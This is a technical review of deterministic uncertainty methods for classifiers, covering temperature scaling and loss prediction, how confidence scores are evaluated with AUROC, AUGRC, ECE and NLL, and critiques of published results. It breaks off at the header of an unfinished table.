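# Deterministic uncertainty methods for classifiers: temperature scaling, loss prediction, correctness prediction and feature density compared

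## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labelling a photograph "cat" or "dog". Neural network classifiers usually attach a probability to the class they choose, but that probability can be close to one even when the choice is wrong. Deterministic uncertainty methods give each prediction a more dependable number using only one trained network. One such method, temperature scaling, rescales the classifier's outputs. Loss prediction and correctness prediction train an extra output to estimate the classifier's loss or its chance of being right. Feature density measures how common the network's internal description of an input was in the training data. A hospital could use such a number to decide which automated diagnoses a doctor should review.

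### From an input to a score

A network reaches its prediction in steps. Its layers first compute features, which are the activations of a hidden layer, usually the last one. A final layer then maps the features to logits, one raw score z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns the K logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the largest p_k. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

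Two confidence scores can be computed from these probabilities alone. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class, 0.67 in this case. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for later methods. The other score is based on the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty, so its negative is used as the confidence score. Unlike MSP, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, the outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95. With only two classes, MSP and negative entropy rank inputs in the same order.

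*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) accepts as a confidence score any function whose output is meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions. The score does not have to be a probability. For example, a log density of −840 qualifies, although it can't be read as the chance that a prediction is correct.

### What makes a method deterministic

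In this report, a deterministic method uses one network with fixed weights and produces one number per input. The main alternatives produce a distribution over predictions, meaning many different probability vectors for the same input. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points, Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly while switching off random units, and Bayesian neural networks keep a distribution over the weights themselves. To use the resulting spread in a decision, one must still reduce it to a number, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tried fourteen ways of doing so in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). The alternatives also require more computation. Jaeger and colleagues drew 50 samples per input for Monte Carlo dropout, whereas the methods studied in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023)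 need a single pass through the network.

The term "deterministic" also has a narrower sense. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) coined it in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* for methods that keep the weights fixed and derive uncertainty from distances or densities in feature space. Mucsányi and colleagues instead apply it to any method that directly returns a single number, which includes temperature scaling, loss prediction and correctness prediction. Postels and colleagues count the spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, as deterministic because its weights are fixed, but Mucsányi and colleagues class it as distributional because it outputs a distribution over probability vectors. Papers on "deterministic methods" may therefore cover different sets of methods.

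### Four tasks and their metrics

Researchers judge confidence scores on four tasks. To see how the tasks differ, suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, listed here in order of confidence, and gets three wrong.

| Confidence | Prediction | Accuracy down to this row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | right | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | right | 1.00 |
| 0.92 | wrong | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.80 |
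| 0.85 | right | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 0.70 |

Misclassification detection, also called failure detection, is the task of ranking wrong predictions below right ones. Its usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly drawn right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The wrong prediction with confidence 0.92 ranks below three right ones, the one at 0.70 below six and the one at 0.55 below all seven, so 16 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

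A higher AUROC does not by itself mean that a system is better. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out that each model makes its own mistakes, so the AUROCs of two models measure performance on different detection problems. Jaeger and colleagues note that a method that makes the classifier worse may raise AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Comparisons that use the same classifier avoid this problem, but others need to report accuracy as well.

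Selective classification takes accuracy into account. The system withholds its prediction when confidence falls below a threshold, and coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. At half coverage, the example keeps the five most confident predictions. Four of them are correct, so accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.70 at full coverage. The average of the last column of the table is 0.85, which estimates the area under the accuracy–coverage curve. Ranking the predictions at random would give 0.70 on average, and ranking every correct prediction above every wrong one would give 0.94.

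This area puts a great deal of weight on the most confident predictions. Suppose that the mistake at 0.92 had been the most confident prediction of all, with everything else in the same order. The area would drop from 0.85 to 0.66, below the level of a random order, even though the AUROC would still be 13/21, or 0.62, and so better than chance. The top-ranked prediction enters the accuracy at every coverage, and at the lowest coverage it is the only one there. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, traced the fault to dividing the errors by the number of predictions kept. They divide by the number of all inputs instead, and for a classifier of accuracy a the area under the new curve (AUGRC, lower is better) becomes

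AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the ten predictions it is 0.095. Moving the mistake to the top raises it to 0.125, which is still better than the 0.15 of a random order. Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six real datasets, and switching from the older metric to this one changed which methods were in the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the confident mistakes that moved the older metric so much were mostly images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Jaeger and colleagues had recommended the older metric as the field's main one in 2022, and Jaeger is also an author of the correction by Traub and colleagues.

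Calibration concerns the numbers themselves rather than their order. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p, so that of 100 predictions at 0.8 about 80 are right. The ten predictions have a mean confidence of 0.823 and an accuracy of 0.70, which makes the classifier overconfident by 0.123. The usual metric, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts n predictions into bins of equal width and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions n_m in bin m:

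ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|

Five bins between 0 and 1 give an ECE of 0.123 for the example. Ten bins give 0.213, because the correct predictions at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 no longer share bins with the overconfident ones. Their confidence is too low, which had offset the overconfidence. Ten predictions are far too few for a stable estimate, but more data does not entirely solve the problem. Ashukha and colleagues note that ECE is a biased estimate and that the bias can differ from model to model.

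Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It is the average of −log p for the true class, which most classifiers already minimise in training, and in expectation it is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. A correct prediction at 0.99 contributes 0.01, while a wrong one at 0.92 contributes at least 2.5, because at most 0.08 is left for the true class. However, NLL depends on ranking as well as calibration, and rescaling the logits changes it. Ashukha and colleagues found that rescaling could reverse the order of the methods they compared, and they recommend comparing NLL only after finding the best scale for each model's logits.

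Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the fourth task. The tester mixes familiar inputs from the ordinary test set with foreign inputs from another source, such as street scenes for an animal classifier, and computes the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by their uncertainty. An AUROC of 0.9 means that a random foreign input has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one nine times in ten. The labels "foreign" and "familiar" don't depend on whether the classifier was right and are the same for every model, so AUROCs in this task are comparable across models.

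### Good ranking, bad probabilities, and the reverse

Subtracting 0.123 from every confidence in the example makes the mean confidence equal the accuracy. The AUROC stays at 0.76 and the accuracy at half coverage stays at 0.80, because the order has not changed. If all ten predictions instead had a confidence of 0.70, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the score would no longer help find the mistakes. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, gives this case as its reason for reporting AUROC together with ECE.

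Both patterns occur in real systems. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 CIFAR-10 classifier gave its wrong predictions an average probability of 0.80, yet MSP separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.93. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 23,391 candidate answers in a system where several agents deliberate. Mean stated confidence was 0.79 but accuracy was 0.52, with an ECE of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.72. The reverse appears in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which tests detectors for a rare kind of conflict in what language models have learned about facts that change over time. The detectors have an ECE below 0.02, but their AUROC ranges from 0.47 to 0.66. When the target is rare, a detector that always outputs a low probability is nearly calibrated.

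Sending the least certain tenth of cases to a reviewer requires only a good ranking, but a rule such as "act only above 0.7" also requires calibrated scores. In the deliberation system, 14% of the candidates scored 0.7 or higher after recalibration, and 91% of those were correct. Recalibration does little to fix a poor ranking, however. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that temperature scaling improves ranking modestly and leaves a gap to the ideal selective classifier.

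### Two questions about distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish shifts that preserve the correct label from shifts that introduce new classes. For a classifier of apes and bears, a blurred photograph or an ape of an unfamiliar breed is a label-preserving shift, while a meerkat is a new class.

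OOD detection tests whether a score reveals that an input is shifted, while misclassification detection on shifted data tests whether the score still ranks errors below correct predictions once the inputs are shifted. Doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at the other. A score of 1 for every sharp photograph and 0 for every blurred one detects blur perfectly, but its AUROC for errors among the blurred photographs is 0.5. A score with the same distribution of values on sharp and blurred photographs is useless for detecting blur, but could still rank every mistake below every correct prediction. Only for new classes does detecting the shift also mean detecting an error, because a classifier with no meerkat class is wrong about every meerkat.

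Much of the older literature measured OOD detection but made claims about error ranking. Jaeger and colleagues observed that most papers on OOD detection named classification failures as their target but tested for foreign inputs, nearly always from new classes. Postels and colleagues made the same criticism of deterministic methods in the narrow sense, noting that a detector can do well at OOD detection without any reference to the classifier whose errors are at stake. They call error ranking "calibration", a looser use of the word than Guo's. Mucsányi and colleagues test the two separately. For detection, they mix equal numbers of clean and moderately corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and measure how well the score separates them. For ranking, they increase the corruption in steps and recompute the AUROC for errors at each level. An engineer checking whether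 a scanner has changed needs the detection result, while a doctor who wants to catch wrong diagnoses from the changed scanner needs the ranking result.

The usual explanation for why one score may fail at both jobs is that uncertainty has two sources. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) describe aleatoric uncertainty as coming from randomness in the data and epistemic uncertainty as coming from the learner's incomplete knowledge. If half of all readers take a scrawled digit for a 1 and half for a 7, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training data won't resolve it. More data would help with an animal that never appeared in training, because that uncertainty is epistemic. A single softmax output gives class probabilities but no measure of how far to trust them, so it can be 0.5 and 0.5 in either case. The benchmark of Hofman, Damke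 and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, is consistent with this explanation. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at selective classification, where both kinds of uncertainty count, but clearly behind the best methods at detecting inputs far from the training data.

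## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

The probabilities move closer together as the temperature T rises, and T = 1 leaves them unchanged. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the MSP is 0.87 at T = 0.5, 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 2. As T grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. The method can also be used with only the probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same answer.

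Dividing the logits by a positive temperature does not change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy are the same at every temperature.

### Fitting the temperature

Guo and colleagues introduced the method for calibrating neural networks. They freeze the trained network, run it on labelled examples it did not see in training, and choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on those examples. Training data would be unsuitable because a large network classifies nearly all of it correctly, which makes its high confidence look justified.

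Suppose a two-class network always has a gap of 4 between its two logits, which gives a confidence of 0.98 on every input, but is right on only 90% of the held-out examples. The NLL is lowest when the confidence equals 0.90, which requires T = 4 / log 9, or about 1.82. In a real network the gap varies from input to input, and a single T can't match confidence to accuracy at every gap. However, the best T makes the mean NLL on the held-out examples equal the mean entropy of the scaled predictions, so the network's average loss is as large as its probabilities imply.

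Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so any minimum the search finds is the global one. Guo and colleagues' search took about ten steps and a fraction of a second. If the network makes no mistakes on the held-out set, however, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit makes every prediction certain. Mattei and Loureiro think the realistic cause is a held-out set that is too small, and they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little smoothing.

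### What Guo and colleagues found

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other corrections on image and text classifiers. One of them, matrix scaling, multiplies the logits by a full K × K matrix and adds an offset for each class. The table gives some of their ECE values.

| Network and dataset | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
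| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 10.37% | 1.18% | 21.87% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| Averaging network, Reuters news | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its failure on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) was due to overfitting. It had 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 images. The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct. An intermediate method with a separate factor for each class learned nearly the same factor for every class. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was mostly a single error of scale.

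Guo and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the calibration error. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. During one phase of a CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation were all associated with higher ECE, although they did not claim causation. The pattern does not hold in general. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) found almost no correlation between ECE and model size across 523 ImageNet classifiers. Within single families of architectures the correlation was strong, but positive in some and negative in others.

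### Does scaling keep inputs in the same order?

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of classes for each input, but it can change the ranking of inputs by confidence, which misclassification detection and selective classification depend on. Sources often say that it leaves the ranking unchanged without distinguishing the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), for instance, states that it preserves the ranking of predictions because the top class stays the same, a reason that applies only to the ranking of classes.

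With two classes, temperature scaling keeps inputs in the same order of confidence. Confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the gap between the two logits, so a larger gap means higher confidence at any T. The AUROC for detecting errors is therefore the same before and after scaling.

With more classes the confidence depends on several gaps. Writing g_k for the distance from the top logit down to the logit of class k,

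MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_k / T)),

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one. Two inputs to a four-class network show what can happen.

| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −1.5, −20, −20 | 0.818 | 0.679 |
| B | 0, −3, −3, −3 | 0.870 | 0.599 |

Input A has one class with a logit 1.5 below the top class and two with logits so low that their contributions are negligible. Input B has three classes with logits 3 below the top class. The top class contributes 1 to the softmax sum. At T = 1, the other classes add exp(−1.5) = 0.223 for A, giving an MSP of 1/1.223, and 3 × exp(−3) = 0.149 for B, so B has the higher MSP. At T = 2, they add exp(−0.75) = 0.472 for A and 3 × exp(−1.5) = 0.669 for B, so A has the higher MSP. The order switches at T = 1.37, where both have an MSP of 0.75.

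Temperature determines how much the distant classes affect the ranking of inputs by MSP. As T approaches zero, this ranking becomes the same as ranking by the gap between the top two logits (1.5 for A, 3 for B). At very high T, it becomes the same as ranking by the top logit minus the average logit (10.4 for A, 2.25 for B). Moving from T = 1 to T = 2 therefore makes the order of A and B wrong if only A is misclassified, and corrects it if only B is. Fitting T doesn't optimise this order, since it minimises NLL.

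Temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by top logit or by the gap between the top two logits, because it divides both confidence scores by the same temperature for every input.

### How much the ranking changes in practice

In the largest test, Galil and colleagues measured AUROC for errors and ECE before and after temperature scaling on 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, using MSP as the confidence score. Scaling improved both AUROC and calibration for most models. Most of the models that gained AUROC had fitted temperatures below 1, while models with temperatures above 1 tended to lose AUROC. One conjecture, based on the formula for MSP, is that a lower temperature helps by reducing the combined weight of the hundreds of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that are irrelevant to a given photograph. If this is right, following the suggestion to forbid temperatures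 below 1 would remove most of the benefit for ranking. ECE got worse for some models, which Galil and colleagues attribute to the fit, because the T with the lowest NLL may not have the lowest ECE.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting misclassified inputs. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.908. Training with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 0.869, and training with label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value, gave 0.819. In their account, these methods bring average confidence into line with accuracy but separate right from wrong predictions less well.

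This is strong evidence against mixup and label smoothing as aids to error detection, but much weaker evidence against temperature scaling. Mixup and label smoothing change the network during training, and so change which mistakes it makes, whereas temperature scaling only rescales the logits of a trained network. Zhu and colleagues make the milder claim that temperature scaling cannot improve failure prediction, which is at least partly compatible with Galil and colleagues' result. Most of the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 belong to families that Guo and colleagues had found overconfident, so their fitted temperatures were probably above 1, the range where Galil and colleagues saw ranking get worse. Later papers disagree about calibration in general. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that popular calibration methods also do worse than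 plain MSP on ImageNet, while *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that suitable calibration techniques can help with failure detection in certain tasks.

A good ranking does not require fitting T by NLL. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed choosing T by the selective-classification metric itself. They used the area under the risk–coverage curve, a metric that Traub and colleagues later criticised, with error rate as the risk. This temperature may leave the probabilities badly calibrated, so a system that needs both a ranking and usable probabilities may need two temperatures.

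Cattelan and Silva tried this and other simple scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. The score they recommend goes beyond a single temperature. It subtracts the average logit from every logit, divides by the overall size of the resulting vector, and takes the largest entry:

confidence = (z_top − mean(z)) / ‖z − mean(z)‖_p

The p-norm ‖v‖_p is (Σ |v_k|^p)^(1/p), and p is tuned on held-out data. With p = 2, input A scores 0.54 and input B scores 0.87. Across the 84 classifiers, simple scores of this kind reduced a normalised version of the risk–coverage area by up to 62%, using at most one labelled example per class for tuning. The gains were largest for classifiers whose MSP was unusually poor. One of these, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below a 5% error rate with MSP, however many inputs it refused. After tuning, it reached a 2% error rate while answering 55% of the inputs. Once the scores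 were tuned, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective classification.

So the choice of scale matters a good deal for classifiers with a defective MSP, and less for the rest.

Temperature also affects conformal prediction, a procedure that returns a set of classes and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A common version adds classes in order of probability until their total passes a threshold, which is set on held-out data. The guarantee holds at any temperature, provided that the engineer chooses T on separate data and that future inputs come from the same distribution. Temperature does change the size of the sets. With the threshold held at 0.9, raising T from 1 to 2 leaves input A's set at two classes but expands input B's from two classes to all four. Mattei and Loureiro discuss a theorem which implies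 that, at a fixed threshold, a higher temperature can never make such a set smaller. In practice the engineer has to set the threshold again after scaling, which restores the chosen frequency but doesn't undo the change in relative set size between inputs like A and inputs like B.

### One temperature for every input

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling needs this assumption, as the two-class network with a constant gap of 4 shows. Its fitted temperature of 1.82 gives a confidence of 0.90, which matches its accuracy on the held-out data. If a new camera reduces the accuracy to 0.70 but leaves the gap at 4, the scaled confidence stays at 0.90 and is too high by 0.20. The right temperature for the new images would be 4.72, but no one could have worked that out from the old data. Real networks behave similarly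 on corrupted photographs, and calibration methods in general get worse on them.

The same problem can arise without any shift. Suppose half of the held-out images are sharp, with an accuracy of 0.99, and half are blurred, with an accuracy of 0.81. The overall accuracy is still 0.90 and the fit still gives T = 1.82. The network is now perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence is 0.09 too low on every sharp image and 0.09 too high on every blurred one.

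Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two networks to tell real political photographs from AI-generated ones. Temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.138 to 0.2545 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.067 to 0.148 for an EfficientNet-B4. Distribution shift cannot be the reason, because Gardoș divided 4,000 images at random into 2,800 for training, 600 for fitting T and 600 for testing, so the images used for fitting T and for testing differ only by chance.

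The published numbers show that scaling softened a network that was already underconfident on many images. The ResNet-18 was right on 93% of the test images. Since confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of its ECE. The rest, at least 0.068 before scaling and about 0.18 after it, must come from underconfidence. The mismatch between NLL and ECE that Galil and colleagues describe doesn't explain the result, because the test NLL also rose, from 0.181 to 0.320. Since T = 1 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, a correct fit can't raise the NLL on the images used for fitting, and with only one parameter it should not come close to doubling the NLL on 600 similar images. The most likely cause is a mistake in the fitting, or a difference between the logits used for the fit and those used in the test. This is an inference, because Gardoș reports neither the fitted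 temperature nor a cause.

Other figures in the same study are also hard to reconcile. In a comparison of preprocessing choices, a ResNet-18 with apparently the same settings has an ECE of 0.026 instead of 0.138. Scaling improved the ResNet-18's ECE from 0.145 to 0.080 on images from generators that were absent from training, where one would expect a fixed temperature to do worst. It would be unwise to draw a conclusion about temperature scaling from this case.

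### Temperatures that depend on the input

When a single temperature is wrong for both the sharp and the blurred images, one remedy is to give each input its own. In the example, T = 0.87 for sharp images and T = 2.76 for blurred ones would make the confidence correct in both groups. Mattei and Loureiro list several methods in which a small neural network computes the temperature from the input. Another method, adaptive temperature scaling, computes it from the logits. Cattelan and Silva point out that their normalisation also, in effect, uses a different temperature for each input, since it divides the logits by the size of the logit vector.

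An input-dependent temperature still can't change the predicted class, because every temperature is positive, but it can change how inputs rank by confidence, even with two classes. For example, an input with a logit gap of 4 and a temperature of 4 gets a confidence of 0.73, while one with a gap of 2 and a temperature of 1 gets 0.88. The temperature can therefore add information that the logit gap lacks, such as whether a photograph is blurred.

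A method with this flexibility must be nonlinear to leave predictions unchanged, because Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only fixed linear transformation of the logits that preserves every predicted class. A nonlinear method has more to learn from the same held-out examples, and a temperature network may be as unreliable on unfamiliar inputs as the classifier it corrects. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why a single temperature works so well, given that the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

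## Loss prediction

Loss prediction adds a small network, called a loss head, that estimates the classifier's loss on each input. Unlike a temperature network, which corrects the classifier's probabilities for each input, it leaves them unchanged. The loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the true class. Computing the loss requires the true label, but the trained head can estimate it without one, so the estimate can serve as an uncertainty score for new inputs.

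### What the head learns

The head reads the features of an input x and outputs one number, u(x). In the simplest version it trains together with the classifier, and each labelled example contributes

loss(x, y) + λ · (u(x) − loss(x, y))²

to the training objective. The first term trains the classifier, the second trains the head, and λ sets the balance between them. Inside the square, the loss counts as a fixed number. Otherwise training could also shrink the square by pushing the classifier's loss towards the head's estimate.

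A squared error is lowest when the estimate equals the average of the target. Take images whose label is class 1 with probability 0.7 and class 2 with probability 0.3, and a classifier that gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105 when the label is class 1 and −log 0.1 = 2.303 when it is class 2. With enough data, u(x) therefore converges to

0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76.

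The classifier's own probabilities imply a much smaller loss, 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33. This is its self-entropy, the average loss it would incur if those probabilities were true. The head can therefore detect overconfidence that the softmax output does not show, if the features contain some sign of it. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) ties this condition to multicalibration, which is calibration within many subgroups of inputs.

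The target is very noisy, however. The mean loss is 0.76, but each image has a loss of either 0.105 or 2.303. The standard deviation is 1.0, so it takes about 100 images with similar features to bring the standard error down to 0.1. The target also changes during training, because the classifier's losses fall.

### Comparing pairs of inputs

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, used predicted loss to decide which unlabelled images were most worth paying people to label, choosing those with the highest predictions. But the loss falls as the classifier trains, and a head trained with the squared error mostly followed this overall fall instead of the differences between images. It chose images less well than earlier methods did.

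Their solution was to train on pairs. If image i has a larger loss than image j, the head incurs the penalty

max(0, 1 − (u_i − u_j)).

If u_i is 0.5 and u_j is 0.2, the penalty is 0.7, and it reaches zero once u_i exceeds u_j by 1. Halving every loss would leave the penalty unchanged, because only their order matters. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) later extended the comparison from pairs to whole lists of examples.

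Yoo and Kweon's head also uses features from several depths of the network. For a ResNet-18, it takes the output of each of the four main blocks, reduces it to 128 numbers, and combines the results into a single estimate. On CIFAR-10, they started with 1,000 labelled images and repeatedly added the 1,000 with the highest predicted loss from a random pool of 10,000. After the last round, the classifier's accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 90.6% for entropy-based selection and 87.6% for random selection. The head correctly predicted which of two test images had the higher loss 91% of the time.

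Yoo and Kweon call loss prediction's advantage over entropy marginal for classification. It was larger in human pose estimation, where the network locates body joints and trains on squared error. The predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with the real loss, compared with 0.45 for an entropy computed from the network's outputs. Loss prediction seems more useful for networks whose output, unlike a classifier's, contains no ready-made measure of uncertainty.

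Training on pairs also changes what the head learns. Suppose one group of images is like those in the earlier example, with a mean loss of 0.76, and on a second group a two-class classifier gives each class 0.5, so its loss is always 0.69. A head trained with the squared error ranks the first group as more uncertain because its mean loss is higher. But in 70% of comparisons, the image from the first group has a loss of only 0.105, so a head trained only on pairs with one image from each group would rank the second group as more uncertain. The pairwise order is better for detecting errors in this case, since the classifier is wrong on 30% of the first group and half of the second.

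### Learning from held-out errors

Neither version of the target helps if the network makes hardly any errors on the training data. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on nearly every training image. The losses are then about 0.001, and a head trained with the squared error learns to output almost zero for every input. A head trained on pairs learns to rank these negligible losses, which may have little to do with how losses rank on new images.

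Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of Yoo and Kweon's method in *DEUP*. Their own method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), trains a separate error predictor on the classifier's losses on held-out examples. If no held-out set is available, they train copies of the classifier on part of the data and collect the copies' losses on the rest. The method therefore needs either held-out labelled data or additional training runs.

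They then subtract an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from the predicted loss, in order to isolate the epistemic part. For cross-entropy the split is exact. The expected loss equals the entropy of the true label distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. In the example,

0.76 = 0.61 + 0.15.

No classifier could get an average loss below 0.61 on these images, but a better-trained one could remove the remaining 0.15. The 0.15 is the part that matters when choosing which images to label. Lahlou and colleagues argue that an error predictor can also detect a kind of epistemic uncertainty that ensembles miss. Ensembles miss it when all their networks make the same mistake, because the networks' agreement looks like certainty.

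The subtraction requires an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which is often unavailable. A laboratory can repeat a measurement and use the variation between results, but an ordinary image dataset has one label per image. Without an estimate, Lahlou and colleagues subtract nothing and treat the total predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They did this in their image experiment, so it tests loss prediction on held-out errors but not the subtraction.

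In that experiment, Lahlou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The classifier had a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so even an image from no known class had a defined loss. They also trained copies of the classifier with some classes left out, to give the error predictor examples of unfamiliar classes. The predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual loss on the SVHN images, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.933 for distinguishing SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images.

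Loss prediction alone doesn't account for the better ordering, because the error predictor also received a density estimate and the variance from another uncertainty method as inputs. Lahlou and colleagues found that the original input alone was not enough. They estimate that training this version takes about as much compute as training five networks, which removes much of the usual advantage over an ensemble.

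### Heads that transfer to new datasets

All of these heads are used on the task they were trained for. A pretrained network could be shipped with a loss head that also works on datasets neither has seen. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven uncertainty methods for this ability, training each on ImageNet and computing its uncertainty scores on three unfamiliar datasets of bird species, car models and products for sale.

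An ImageNet classifier has no outputs for the new classes, so the benchmark counts an error when an image's nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to a different class. The AUROC for detecting these errors is called R-AUROC.

Loss prediction had the highest R-AUROC (0.568) among the methods built on a vision transformer and the fourth highest among those built on a ResNet-50. The highest score across both groups was 0.569, from a ResNet-50 method that represents each image as a probability distribution in feature space. Kirchhof and colleagues still judged loss prediction the best method overall, because its features also worked well for nearest-neighbour retrieval.

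These scores are not far above chance. A ResNet-50 trained on the new classes reached 0.68 using only the entropy of its output. Even the score of 0.568 benefited from validation data from the new datasets, which the benchmark uses to choose settings such as the learning rate. R-AUROC on ImageNet barely predicted R-AUROC on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.09 across all the models and settings.

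*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the difficulty to training the loss prediction head jointly with the classifier. The head's gradients flow back into the layers the two share, where they conflict with the classifier's gradients and damage the features. Earlier implementations limited the damage by stopping training early. Yoo and Kweon blocked the head's gradients for the last 80 of 200 training epochs. The 2024 design blocks them throughout, so the classifier trains exactly as it would without the head.

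This separation also makes training much faster. Kirchhof and colleagues finish training the classifier, run it over the training images and store the features and losses, then train the head on only these stored values. For a large vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, this cut training time on one graphics processor from 18 days to about two and a half hours. They used Yoo and Kweon's pairwise target with a margin of 0.1 so that users could later adapt the head to a loss with a different scale.

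On the three datasets of the URL benchmark, the changes raised the share of images with a correct nearest neighbour by 0.065. R-AUROC rose by only 0.021, less than the variation of 0.030 between runs, so blocking the gradients protected the features but did not clearly improve the uncertainty score. Moving from ordinary ImageNet to ImageNet-21k added another 0.028.

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested the head on twelve datasets it had not been trained on and compared it with the entropy of the original classifier's probabilities over its 21,000 classes. The table gives some of the R-AUROC values.

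| Dataset | Loss head | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
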